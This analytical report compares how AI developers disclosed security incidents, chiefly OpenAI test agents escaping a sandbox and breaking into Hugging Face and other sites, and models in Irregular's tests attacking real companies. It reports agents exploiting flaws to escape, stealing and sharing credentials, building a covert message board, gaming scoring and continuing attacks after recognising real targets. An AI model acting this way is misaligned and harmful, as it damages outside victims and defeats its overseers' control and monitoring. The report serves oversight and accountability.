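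In mid-September Nightmare Eclipse identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former MSRC employee in Germany. Kovacs (2026), in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity*, reports the same name. Naceri says Microsoft told him in September 2024 that he would lose his job because it was concerned he had shared information about a vulnerability with outsiders. He says the company never gave him details and that a German court upheld the dismissal. Microsoft had not responded publicly to this account when Burnel summarised it.

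Naceri now describes the releases as a protest against his dismissal and says that "it was never about the bounties". If so, a more courteous reply to his bug reports would probably not have stopped him. The case would also be weaker evidence than it first seemed for the view that poor communication drives researchers to publish. The critics' point about frightening other researchers still holds, because those researchers could not have known this in May.

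Microsoft responded more usefully when Naceri published SignDrop, another Windows flaw, on 10 November. It said that it was investigating, that it had no evidence of attacks and that Defender blocked attempts to exploit the flaw, according to Slashdot's *Windows 0-Day Dropped By Disgruntled Researcher Hands Hackers System Rights* (2026). Windows users could learn more about the immediate danger from that short statement than from the whole May post. Will Dormann, an outside researcher, said that the attack worked on only one of his many machines, which helped readers judge how widespread the problem was.

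### What the other large developers write about

There is no known count of each large AI developer's security posts, so we can't rank developers by how often they publish them. The posts about jailbreaks and AI flaws vary considerably in subject.

Anthropic published both a statement of position and a technical account during the Fable 5 dispute. The technical account informs the public well because it covers the cause of the problem, the fix, and the fix's drawbacks for legitimate users.

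Google has written mostly about its bounty programmes. These posts help researchers decide whether to submit a report, but they don't help users judge a particular flaw. OpenAI's posts about outside reports have also been announcements of bounties and their rules. OpenAI and Anthropic each published posts in 2026 about incidents involving their own models.

Neither Meta nor SpaceXAI is known to have published a post about any of the jailbreaks reported to it in the cases above, so readers have no known company account to compare with the finder's. Either company may have written about its security in general.

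Even a reliable count of security posts would need careful interpretation. Microsoft has more commercial reasons to publish warnings than a company with only a chatbot, because it has sold software to businesses for decades and also sells security products. Ten posts about flaws in other companies' models would reveal less about Microsoft's security than one dated account of a jailbreak that worked on Copilot.

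## How did OpenAI disclose its models' intrusion into Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The models had got out of a test environment where OpenAI was measuring how well they could attack software. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion five days earlier, without knowing who was responsible. Both companies have since published detailed accounts, which outsiders can compare for the days when the models were inside Hugging Face's systems. For what OpenAI's staff knew before and after those days, outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own account.

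### The timeline

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which can use tools and work for long periods without a person directing them. It left out the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure what the models could do without them. The models escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a program meant to give them limited access to software packages.

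Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The dates of the first and last recorded actions come from Hugging Face's reconstruction, which *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length. Times are in UTC.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission |
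| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run; they decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of the package software, and rebuilds it |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first gives the agents secret data |
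| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its first notice |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert goes off about activity inside OpenAI's own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first post |

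OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts are fairly consistent. Hugging Face found that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its network, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*, and OpenAI's date for the first stolen secrets gives nearly the same figure. Hugging Face's record starts a day after the escape, probably because the company could not see what happened inside OpenAI. It worked from its own logs and from logs it recovered from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base.

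The agents triggered the 19 July alert by attacking OpenAI's research network, six days after their intrusion into Hugging Face had ended. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because its attacker had used them, which was how OpenAI learned that the two cases were connected (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

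### Where "ten days" comes from

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, counts the ten days from 11 July. The length of the delay depends on which two events it is measured between.

| Interval | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Escape to detection | 8 to 19 July | 11 |
| Start of the intrusion to detection | 11 to 19 July | 8 |
| Detection to telling Hugging Face | 19 to 20 July | 1 |
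| Detection to publication | 19 to 21 July | 2 |
| Start of the intrusion to telling Hugging Face | 11 to 20 July | 9 |
| Start of the intrusion to publication | 11 to 21 July | 10 |

The headline's figure of ten days is correct for the public announcement, but OpenAI told Hugging Face privately a day earlier. By its own account, OpenAI took eight days to notice anything and then told Hugging Face within about a day, so the delay was mostly a failure of monitoring, though the headline suggests that OpenAI knew all along and kept quiet.

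But a short gap between detection and notification deserves little credit if the detection came late. A company that barely monitors its agents could notify every victim within a day of discovering an intrusion and still leave them unaware of it for months.

OpenAI's disclosure also looks slower if measured from the first warning. Its staff saw an agent reach the internet in late May, nearly eight weeks before the company contacted Hugging Face about the intrusion. They had no break-in like July's to report at that point, but Hugging Face would have wanted to know about an incident on 26 May, when agents in an unrelated run found six Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this incident was connected to the July intrusion.

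### What the first accounts contained

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days after the intrusion ended. The company explained that a malicious dataset had run code on its servers and that the attacker had reached some internal datasets and credentials. It listed its repairs, gave an address for questions, and reported that it had told law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity, which they could do the same day. The company did not give exact dates, and it said it did not yet know whether the attack had affected customers' data or which AI model the attacker had used.

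OpenAI (2026) filled the largest gap on 21 July by identifying the models responsible as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and "an even more capable pre-release model". It also explained the test, admitted reducing the models' safeguards, and described in outline how they got out and what they were looking for.

The post does not date the escape, the intrusion or OpenAI's discovery of either. It also omits the administrator-level compromise that staff had cleaned up on 5 July, and gives Hugging Face's users no advice. OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the attack on OpenAI's own network, but readers could easily have thought OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face.

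Some of these gaps are excusable, since OpenAI had made the connection only the day before and called its findings preliminary. It is harder to excuse OpenAI for leaving out the dates of the alert and of the conversation with Hugging Face, because its responders had been there for both.

### What came out later

Hugging Face published its full analysis on 27 July, and OpenAI updated its post the next day. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compares the two. Hugging Face's 23-page analysis covered about 17,600 agent actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had read was five datasets apparently related to the test. It also identified the AI models that had refused to help analyse the attack as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which it had not named in the first notice.

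Hugging Face also admitted its own mistake. According to the security company Anzenna, the analysis showed that Hugging Face's systems had recognised the attack but had not raised the alert's priority, so the alert never reached the staff on call. In its first notice, Hugging Face had listed faster alerts among its improvements without explaining why it needed them.

Some of the analysis was wrong at first. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists later corrections to the length of the campaign, the description of the datasets and, on 30 July, the role of other organisations. Forlini reports that Hugging Face made one change "quietly", to clarify that the agents had broken into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and not into Modal itself. That is not ideal, but Hugging Face made the 30 July correction in three days, far faster than Microsoft corrected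 its post on Storm-0558.

OpenAI's seven points were brief but useful. OpenAI named JFrog's Artifactory as the package software the models had exploited, and disclosed that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services. The "pre-release model" turned out to be a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI put the dated updates at the top of the original post, so readers can see what changed.

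In a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI traced the incident back to May, when an agent stuck on a task left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and replied, and the agents eventually created an improvised message board where they shared stolen credentials and ways to reach the internet.

The 26 August report added what OpenAI's staff had seen of this and when. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* highlights what they saw in late May and the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. OpenAI said the leaders who handled the 5 July compromise did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

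OpenAI accepted slightly more blame in one account than in another published the same day. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that they "should have". The post is also more specific about what went wrong. OpenAI already had software that monitored agents' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. It estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI had already spent a month studying the incident, so the software should be expected to do well on it.

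Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that OpenAI's report was less technical than Hugging Face's and contained neither code nor any of the agent messages OpenAI had shown at Black Hat. OpenAI also left out the prompt it had given the agents, so readers can't judge how far the prompt encouraged the attack. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants companies to be required to publish both what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did.

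### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI also allowed an investigation by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' raw reasoning. The researchers said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

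The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) points out that earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents. The reviewers also found that the agents had worked out how to produce answers within hours, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could pass off those answers as honest ones. Both companies had previously written that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers.

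However, Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI chose the period for the review, 7 to 13 July. The researchers therefore examined how the agents behaved, and the period excludes both the missed warnings of May and June and the days in which OpenAI found out about the intrusion and disclosed it. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its key findings but has published no separate account of those days. Hugging Face is the only other party that could confirm the dates of the contacts on 17 and 20 July.

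### Was the first post marketing?

OpenAI titled its first post "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Timnit Gebru, who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "a masterclass in branding and marketing", according to Combs in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* She objected to presenting the incident as a partnership when one company had caught the other attacking it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute compared the post to a chemical company marvelling at the strength of a product that had eaten through its container.

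Security specialists made similar complaints in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* Marcus Hutchins called the post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, head of security at the software company Box, thought both companies came out of it looking too good, with OpenAI showing off a frightening capability while presenting itself as responsible.

OpenAI's post supports much of this. OpenAI ended by inviting security teams to apply for access to its models and included a grateful quotation from Delangue. It said the primary lesson was that security must keep pace with capabilities. That description flatters OpenAI, because its agents had escaped from a test that staff already had reason to stop. The post also contains no apology.

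However, OpenAI made a damaging admission within two days of the alert on 19 July: a model it was selling had taken part in a break-in at another company. METR said that OpenAI's release of transcripts "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. The disclosure also seems to have prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and Anthropic soon reported similar breaches, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*.

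OpenAI had less choice about coming forward than its speed suggests. Hugging Face told OpenAI on 20 July that it had found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers while investigating the intrusion. Hugging Face might well have identified OpenAI without help, and OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent after that conversation. OpenAI deserves more credit for the August report, because outsiders had no obvious way to learn about the late-May sighting or the 27 June decision.

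### What others revealed in September

OpenAI wrote in July that it had found "a small number of cases" in which models used exposed credentials on other services, but nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion. It promised to keep notifying the owners of those services directly. In September, outsiders publicized two more sets of incidents before OpenAI did.

The first involved DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in a decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported on 4 September that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on it. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had known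 about it for weeks. OpenAI's August post had described agents leaving notes for each other in outside systems, but illustrated this with a made-up web address.

According to Calcalist, OpenAI said in its defence that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that its developers did not intend. It promised to publish a framework. The lack of a standard is a poor explanation here, because OpenAI did not need a theory of misalignment to say that the agents had filled up somebody else's website. It would be a fair explanation for uncertainty about strange behaviour inside a laboratory.

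Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that independent researchers then identified at least 12 more affected websites. In a letter dated 9 September, the office of US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI for a list of every such incident. The letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that related incidents "have been happening for a while".

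The Australian case was more serious. In June, OpenAI's agents broke into a Medicare data portal that held non-public information, though they did not reach individuals' medical records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September and said OpenAI had told the government almost three months after it happened. OpenAI sent the warning by email to a public inbox, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

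Those three months are counted from the break-in, as are the nine days in the Hugging Face case, so they include the time before OpenAI knew. But this time OpenAI accepted that it had also been slow after finding out. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologises, which the July post did not. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised again to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. By then, OpenAI had notified Australia about a sixth government site.

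Part of the explanation is the amount of material. OpenAI put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny. On 26 September Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still reviewing tens of thousands of episodes, which may not all have been break-ins. The totals also depend heavily on what a company counts. It could truthfully report the Hugging Face intrusion as one incident, about 700 agents or 17,600 recorded actions.

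## How did four companies disclose the same testing failure?

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. It found that they had broken into three organisations during tests involving Irregular, a company that measures how well AI models can attack software. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google had also broken into real systems during Irregular's tests.

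This case is the closest available comparison of how AI companies disclose incidents. The four companies used the same supplier, were affected by what Irregular calls the same issue, and apparently all knew about it by the end of July 2026. Anthropic told the public on 30 July and Google on 18 September, 50 days later. The incidents differed in seriousness, which may partly explain the gap.

### What went wrong in the tests

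Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is based in Tel Aviv, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*. Its tests include "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a made-up target and retrieve hidden information. Developers often switch off some safeguards for these tests, as OpenAI did in ExploitGym. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told they had no internet access, but the connection was open.

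Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes in detail one exercise in which models had to help a malicious employee get into a company's database. Irregular had invented the company's name without realising that a real website had the same name. It gave the models the internal addresses of the simulated target, and nearly all of them stayed within those addresses. A few went to the real website and broke in.

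Anthropic, OpenAI and press accounts of Google's case all describe a break-in that began with a shared name. Irregular wrote that different models had targeted the domain, so several companies' models probably broke into the same organisation. The four companies announced eight victims in total, but at least one organisation was probably counted more than once.

### Anthropic's post

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives by far the fullest account. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found six runs that had led to break-ins. It groups them into three incidents:

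- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In each run it recognised that the system was real, and carried on.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code written in the Python language. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude stole and used to get further in.
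- In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic began the review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests that day. It had identified all three incidents by Friday, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. It still had not managed to reach one of the three organisations when it published the post three days later.

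That is quick, although an organisation whose credentials had been stolen would have wanted to know on the Friday. The weekend also mattered for Irregular's other clients, because if Irregular was still running tests for them, their models could have reached the internet through the same open connection. The published accounts don't cover whether those tests were still running.

Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the break-ins, because the two victims it had reached hadn't noticed them. It also admitted that neither it nor Irregular had noticed them, though the earliest dated from April. It blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access, and listed precautions that both companies could have taken, such as checking the connection before each test and monitoring the tests. It withheld most of the transcripts to protect the victims, but promised to release a lightly redacted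 transcript of the PyPI attack within a week.

The post is less complete about who was affected. Anthropic counts three organisations, but its malicious software ran on 14 systems besides the security company's scanner. Anthropic told the PyPI team about the attack but doesn't say who owned those 14 systems or whether anyone warned the owners.

Anthropic's comparison of itself with OpenAI also needs some caution. It pointed out that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape, whereas Claude had used an open connection. It called its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and test. That description was generous to Opus 4.7, which had recognised four times that it was attacking a real system and had not stopped.

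A month later Anthropic revised that judgement. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it attributed the incidents to a security failure and two alignment problems. The alignment problems were motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its target is real, and a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also disclosed that it had generally checked only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests were over.

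The remedies in the August post are specific enough for other companies to copy. Anthropic asked outside testers to check before every test that the environment is sealed, and to tell models not to use the internet instead of telling them they have no access to it.

Outside review was slower. In July, Anthropic was discussing a review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts. At the end of August, it was still "planning to work with METR", so readers had to rely on Anthropic's own account of how its models had reasoned.

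### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI (2026) published *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* on 4 August, six days after Irregular told it about the problem. OpenAI reported that one of its models had exploited a basic weakness in a real website, then found and used credentials to operate the site. The company blamed a misconfiguration in the test environment. Irregular had paused the tests and was still investigating. OpenAI promised to review its rules for outside testing.

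OpenAI's post leaves out the date of the break-in, the model's name and the kind of data involved. About the data, OpenAI wrote only that Irregular had found no impact "beyond the affected site's own data". It also wrote that "affected third parties were notified", without saying when or by whom.

The same post is much more informative about a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI had deliberately given models internet access and found 19 events in which they went beyond the test's limits. OpenAI describes the two that involved its GPT-5.6 Sol, gives the date AISI detected the activity, and reports that AISI contained it within about an hour.

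CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in Irregular's tests. OpenAI names that model only in the AISI case, so CyberScoop may have confused the two cases. OpenAI could have prevented this by naming the model involved in each.

AISI may also have influenced when OpenAI published. It told OpenAI about its findings on 3 August and published its report the next day, so OpenAI had good reason to comment then. Anthropic had already named Irregular publicly, and reporters were likely to ask who else used it. OpenAI still published its own account, and no journalist is known to have reported the Irregular break-in first.

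Meta gave much less detail. By 6 August it had sent reporters a statement, quoted in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026). Meta confirmed that its model had exploited a flaw in another company's service after Irregular's misconfiguration gave the model internet access. It said it had learned of this from Irregular and would "issue a full retrospective once we have all the facts".

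A short statement was reasonable while Meta was still investigating, but it did not identify the model or describe the victim, the data or any repairs. Meta also set no date for the retrospective. It is unclear whether Meta volunteered the news. Other journalists cite a Wall Street Journal report for the confirmation, and the Journal's reporter may have asked Meta first.

### Google

Google confirmed its incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May. It got into one by guessing passwords and into the other two with credentials from a public repository. The model stopped once it identified the companies as real. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that it took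 no information.

Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said in a statement that Gemini had accessed "websites it thought were part of the test" (Kitson, 2026, *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*). She said her team had contacted the affected organisations and worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's procedures. She did not say when her team had contacted the organisations or describe any change to Google's own procedures.

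Google had known about the break-ins for about seven weeks. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that the company learned of them at the end of July and did not think it had to disclose them publicly.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public account | 30 July | 4 August | By 6 August | 18 September |
| Days after Anthropic | – | 5 | 7 at most | 50 |
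| Who spoke first? | Anthropic | OpenAI, as far as is known | Unclear | The Wall Street Journal |
| Medium | Blog post | Blog post | Press statement | Press statement |
| Victims | Three organisations, one not yet reached | One website | One outside service | Three companies |
| Data | Credentials and access to several hundred database rows | Credentials; other data not described | Not described | Reportedly none taken |
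| Cause | Open internet connection after a misunderstanding | Irregular's misconfiguration | Irregular's misconfiguration | Model mistook real sites for part of the test; Irregular blamed the open connection |
| Remedies | Several, with more detail in August | Tests paused; review of testing rules promised | None described | Changes at the testing partner |

### Where the accounts conflict

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four companies in late July. Anthropic says it found the problem itself and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular's post supports Anthropic's account, because Irregular wrote that it had taken steps to contain the problem after working on it with a customer. Irregular later told Sabin that "relevant labs were notified in late July", which leaves open who notified whom.

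Anthropic probably told Irregular, which then told the other three companies. OpenAI's date of 29 July fits that order. Irregular had missed real break-ins in its own tests for about three months and, if this order is right, learned of them only because a client pointed them out.

Constantin also dates the incidents to May. Google's were in May, but Anthropic's earliest were in April, and OpenAI and Meta gave no dates. An organisation checking its logs for an intruder would need to know which month to search.

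A larger disagreement is over how many failures there were. Irregular describes everything its clients disclosed as one issue that came from "a single evaluation scenario". Anthropic wrote that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario, and its PyPI attack did not depend on a company's name. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." The open connection may have been a single mistake, but it led to several break-ins by different methods.

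The companies also divided the blame differently. OpenAI and Meta attributed the open connection to Irregular. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it was approaching the fixes as though it alone were responsible. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which fits Anthropic's version better. If that account is right, the developers should also have checked the arrangements.

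### What Irregular would not say

When Anthropic published its post, Irregular made its first public comment. It wrote on X that dealing with these risks would require "closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem", according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) reported on 7 August asking Irregular whether the problem had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and they could not "go into further details". The spokesperson called the known cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and said there were "no current open issues", but would not clarify whether that meant faulty settings or undisclosed break-ins.

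Google had learned of its incidents about a week earlier, so the accurate answer was yes. Irregular may have had a duty to keep its clients' business confidential. It could have confirmed that there was another client without naming it, but there are so few large AI developers that reporters would soon have contacted Google.

Confidentiality is a much weaker excuse for what Irregular published on 14 August. Irregular wrote that it had timed its report to follow "public comments from all relevant customers". Only three customers had commented, so readers would have concluded that no others were involved. In September, Irregular confirmed that Google's incidents involved the same problem. Irregular could have left the statement about customers' comments out of its August report without revealing anything about Google.

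The August post also omits the total number of incidents. Irregular wrote that they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations but didn't say how many simulations it had run, so readers can't calculate the total. Anthropic published both counts, six runs out of 141,006, which comes to about one in 23,500.

Woodward complained of "marketing spin" and said an outside reader could not disprove anything in the post. He was mostly right, since Irregular gave almost no dates and no way to verify its repairs. The Record criticized Irregular for not saying whether the victims had been told, but that criticism appears to be mistaken, because Irregular wrote in the post that it made sure they were. Irregular did not say when they were told or which company told them.

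Irregular wrote that it had disabled the affected test and reviewed the logs. It said it was also having staff check more of what models did and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It did not mention a more drastic step that Semafor had reported, citing an anonymous source: cutting off all internet access for the models it tests until it had a new way to contain them.

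AISI's disclosure shows that a testing body can be more open than Irregular was. According to The Record, AISI's August report on its own case named the models and said how many incidents there were, what happened and when they were detected. AISI also promised an independent review. The comparison is a little unfair to Irregular, since AISI is a public body and found that no harm had occurred. But Irregular could have given the total number of incidents without identifying a client or helping an attacker.

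Anthropic had urged other developers to review their own tests. Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceXAI are not known to have said publicly whether they did, or whether Irregular tests their models. Any of them may have reviewed its tests without announcing it, or answered a journalist's question in a story that few people noticed.

### Why did Google wait?

Anthropic and OpenAI each published within about a week of learning what had happened, and Meta took only slightly longer to confirm its case, so only Google's delay needs much explanation.

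One possible reason is that the victims asked for time or privacy, but no company has mentioned such a request. Anthropic showed that a developer can describe a break-in without naming the victim, and it published before it had reached all three victims. A victim might reasonably want a few days to replace its passwords before publication, but probably not seven weeks.

A separate investigation could also have delayed Google, which first heard of the problem from Irregular. OpenAI and Meta also first heard of it from Irregular, but they commented publicly while still investigating. By the time Google confirmed the incidents, it had contacted the victims, and Irregular said it had fixed all known problems "weeks ago".

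Google's best defence is that its incidents were less serious than Anthropic's. If Gemini took nothing and stopped when it recognised that its targets were real companies, Google could reasonably have thought it enough to tell the victims privately. However, outsiders have little evidence beyond the companies' own accounts. The break-ins also mattered beyond the three victims, because they showed that the fault had affected a fourth major developer, which Irregular was refusing to confirm or deny at the time.

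Google's concern for its reputation would explain the delay equally well. While Google said nothing, the coverage was about its competitors. It also had some reason to expect unfair headlines. In Kitson's headline, the models "broke out of sandbox", although Irregular had left the connection open. No document or witness shows that concern for its reputation influenced Google. The company evidently did not plan to publish, but one would expect that whether it considered the incidents minor or embarrassing. A written rule from before July on which incidents Google discloses would be better evidence of its reasons than an explanation given after a newspaper had the story.

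Companies can also disclose incidents to help their reputations. In its July post, Anthropic could present itself as the company that had looked for problems and found them, and it listed ways its case differed from OpenAI's. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Maundrill that finding the same problem at several companies was either "a stunt" or a sign that they had not been paying attention. A stunt seems unlikely in Google's case, since it kept quiet until a newspaper found out. Inattention is consistent with all four cases, since none of the companies is known to have noticed the break-ins before late July.

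## How soon should a company speak, and what does the law require?

Google kept quiet about its three break-ins for about seven weeks because it did not think it had to disclose them publicly. Even if it was right, it may still have owed a regulator a report, because most laws on AI and software incidents require companies to report to an authority. What companies tell everyone else is mostly a matter of custom.

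How soon a company should speak also depends on whom it needs to tell. It can face four separate time limits: for replying to the person who reported a flaw, fixing the flaw and publishing an advisory, notifying victims or regulators of an incident, and answering a journalist. These start at different times and last from a few hours to several months, so a company can easily meet one and miss another. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the July intrusion within a day of tracing it, but said nothing publicly about the German wiki for weeks.

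### Replying to the person who reported a flaw

Acknowledging a report takes the least work of any step in the response. CISA suggests replying within two or three business days, and OpenAI aims for three for reports of security flaws. The same period would suit jailbreak reports, since confirming receipt takes no longer when the problem is hard to fix.

An automated reply technically meets this deadline, and companies promise much less about how soon a person will read the report and respond. OpenAI tells people who report vulnerabilities that it will send updates "when there is noteworthy information to share", which sets no deadline and doesn't guarantee an update.

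### How long a vendor gets to fix a flaw

Several organisations that find or coordinate vulnerabilities publish the period they allow before they go public.

| Organisation | Usual period | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Shorter if attackers are using the flaw; longer if the fix means changing a technical standard |
| Transluce | 60 days | Longer by agreement if the developer is making a real effort |
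| Google Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 after a patch | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw; up to 14 days' grace if a patch is nearly ready |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | Not known |
| OpenAI, for flaws in other companies' software | None | It may publish if the vendor does not respond or act |

CERT/CC calls 45 days "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization" and doubts that a shorter one would help. It publishes unpatched flaws because, in its experience, when flaws aren't disclosed responsibly, researchers often feel they must publish the details themselves to force the vendor to act.

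Google Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. Under its *90+30 policy*, if a vendor releases a patch on day 47, the team publishes the details on day 77, which gives customers 30 days to install the patch. A vendor with no patch by day 90 normally gets no extra time. VulnCheck, a security company, allows 120 days for a fix or an advisory.

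The two main international standards do not set a single deadline for a patch. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how vendors receive reports and publish advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how they investigate and fix flaws internally. The 45-day and 90-day deadlines are the policies of particular organisations, and vendors take them seriously because those organisations will publish the flaws when the time runs out.

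OpenAI gives itself more freedom to publish the flaws it finds than it gives people who find flaws in its products. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that the company discovers in other people's software. OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing, but reserves the right to publish without it if the vendor "has not acted with appropriate diligence". OpenAI asks outsiders who report flaws in its own products to keep the details private until it has a fix or an adequate workaround, and its policy for these reports mentions no exception if OpenAI is slow.

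Transluce may skip the advance warning if a developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. Several large developers offer no clear safe harbour for jailbreak testing, so this exception could apply to them.

These periods may now be too long. People who hunt for bugs with AI tools have noticed people working separately report the same flaw within days of each other, and an attacker with the same tools could find it just as fast. The extra 30 days after a patch also serve little purpose for a hosted chatbot, because customers have nothing to install.

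### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provides the best evidence that disclosure speeds up repairs. Using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information site, the study estimated that once a flaw became public, the vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws. The study measured the effect of publication itself, so it supports deadlines only indirectly. A deadline should speed up repairs if vendors expect publication to follow.

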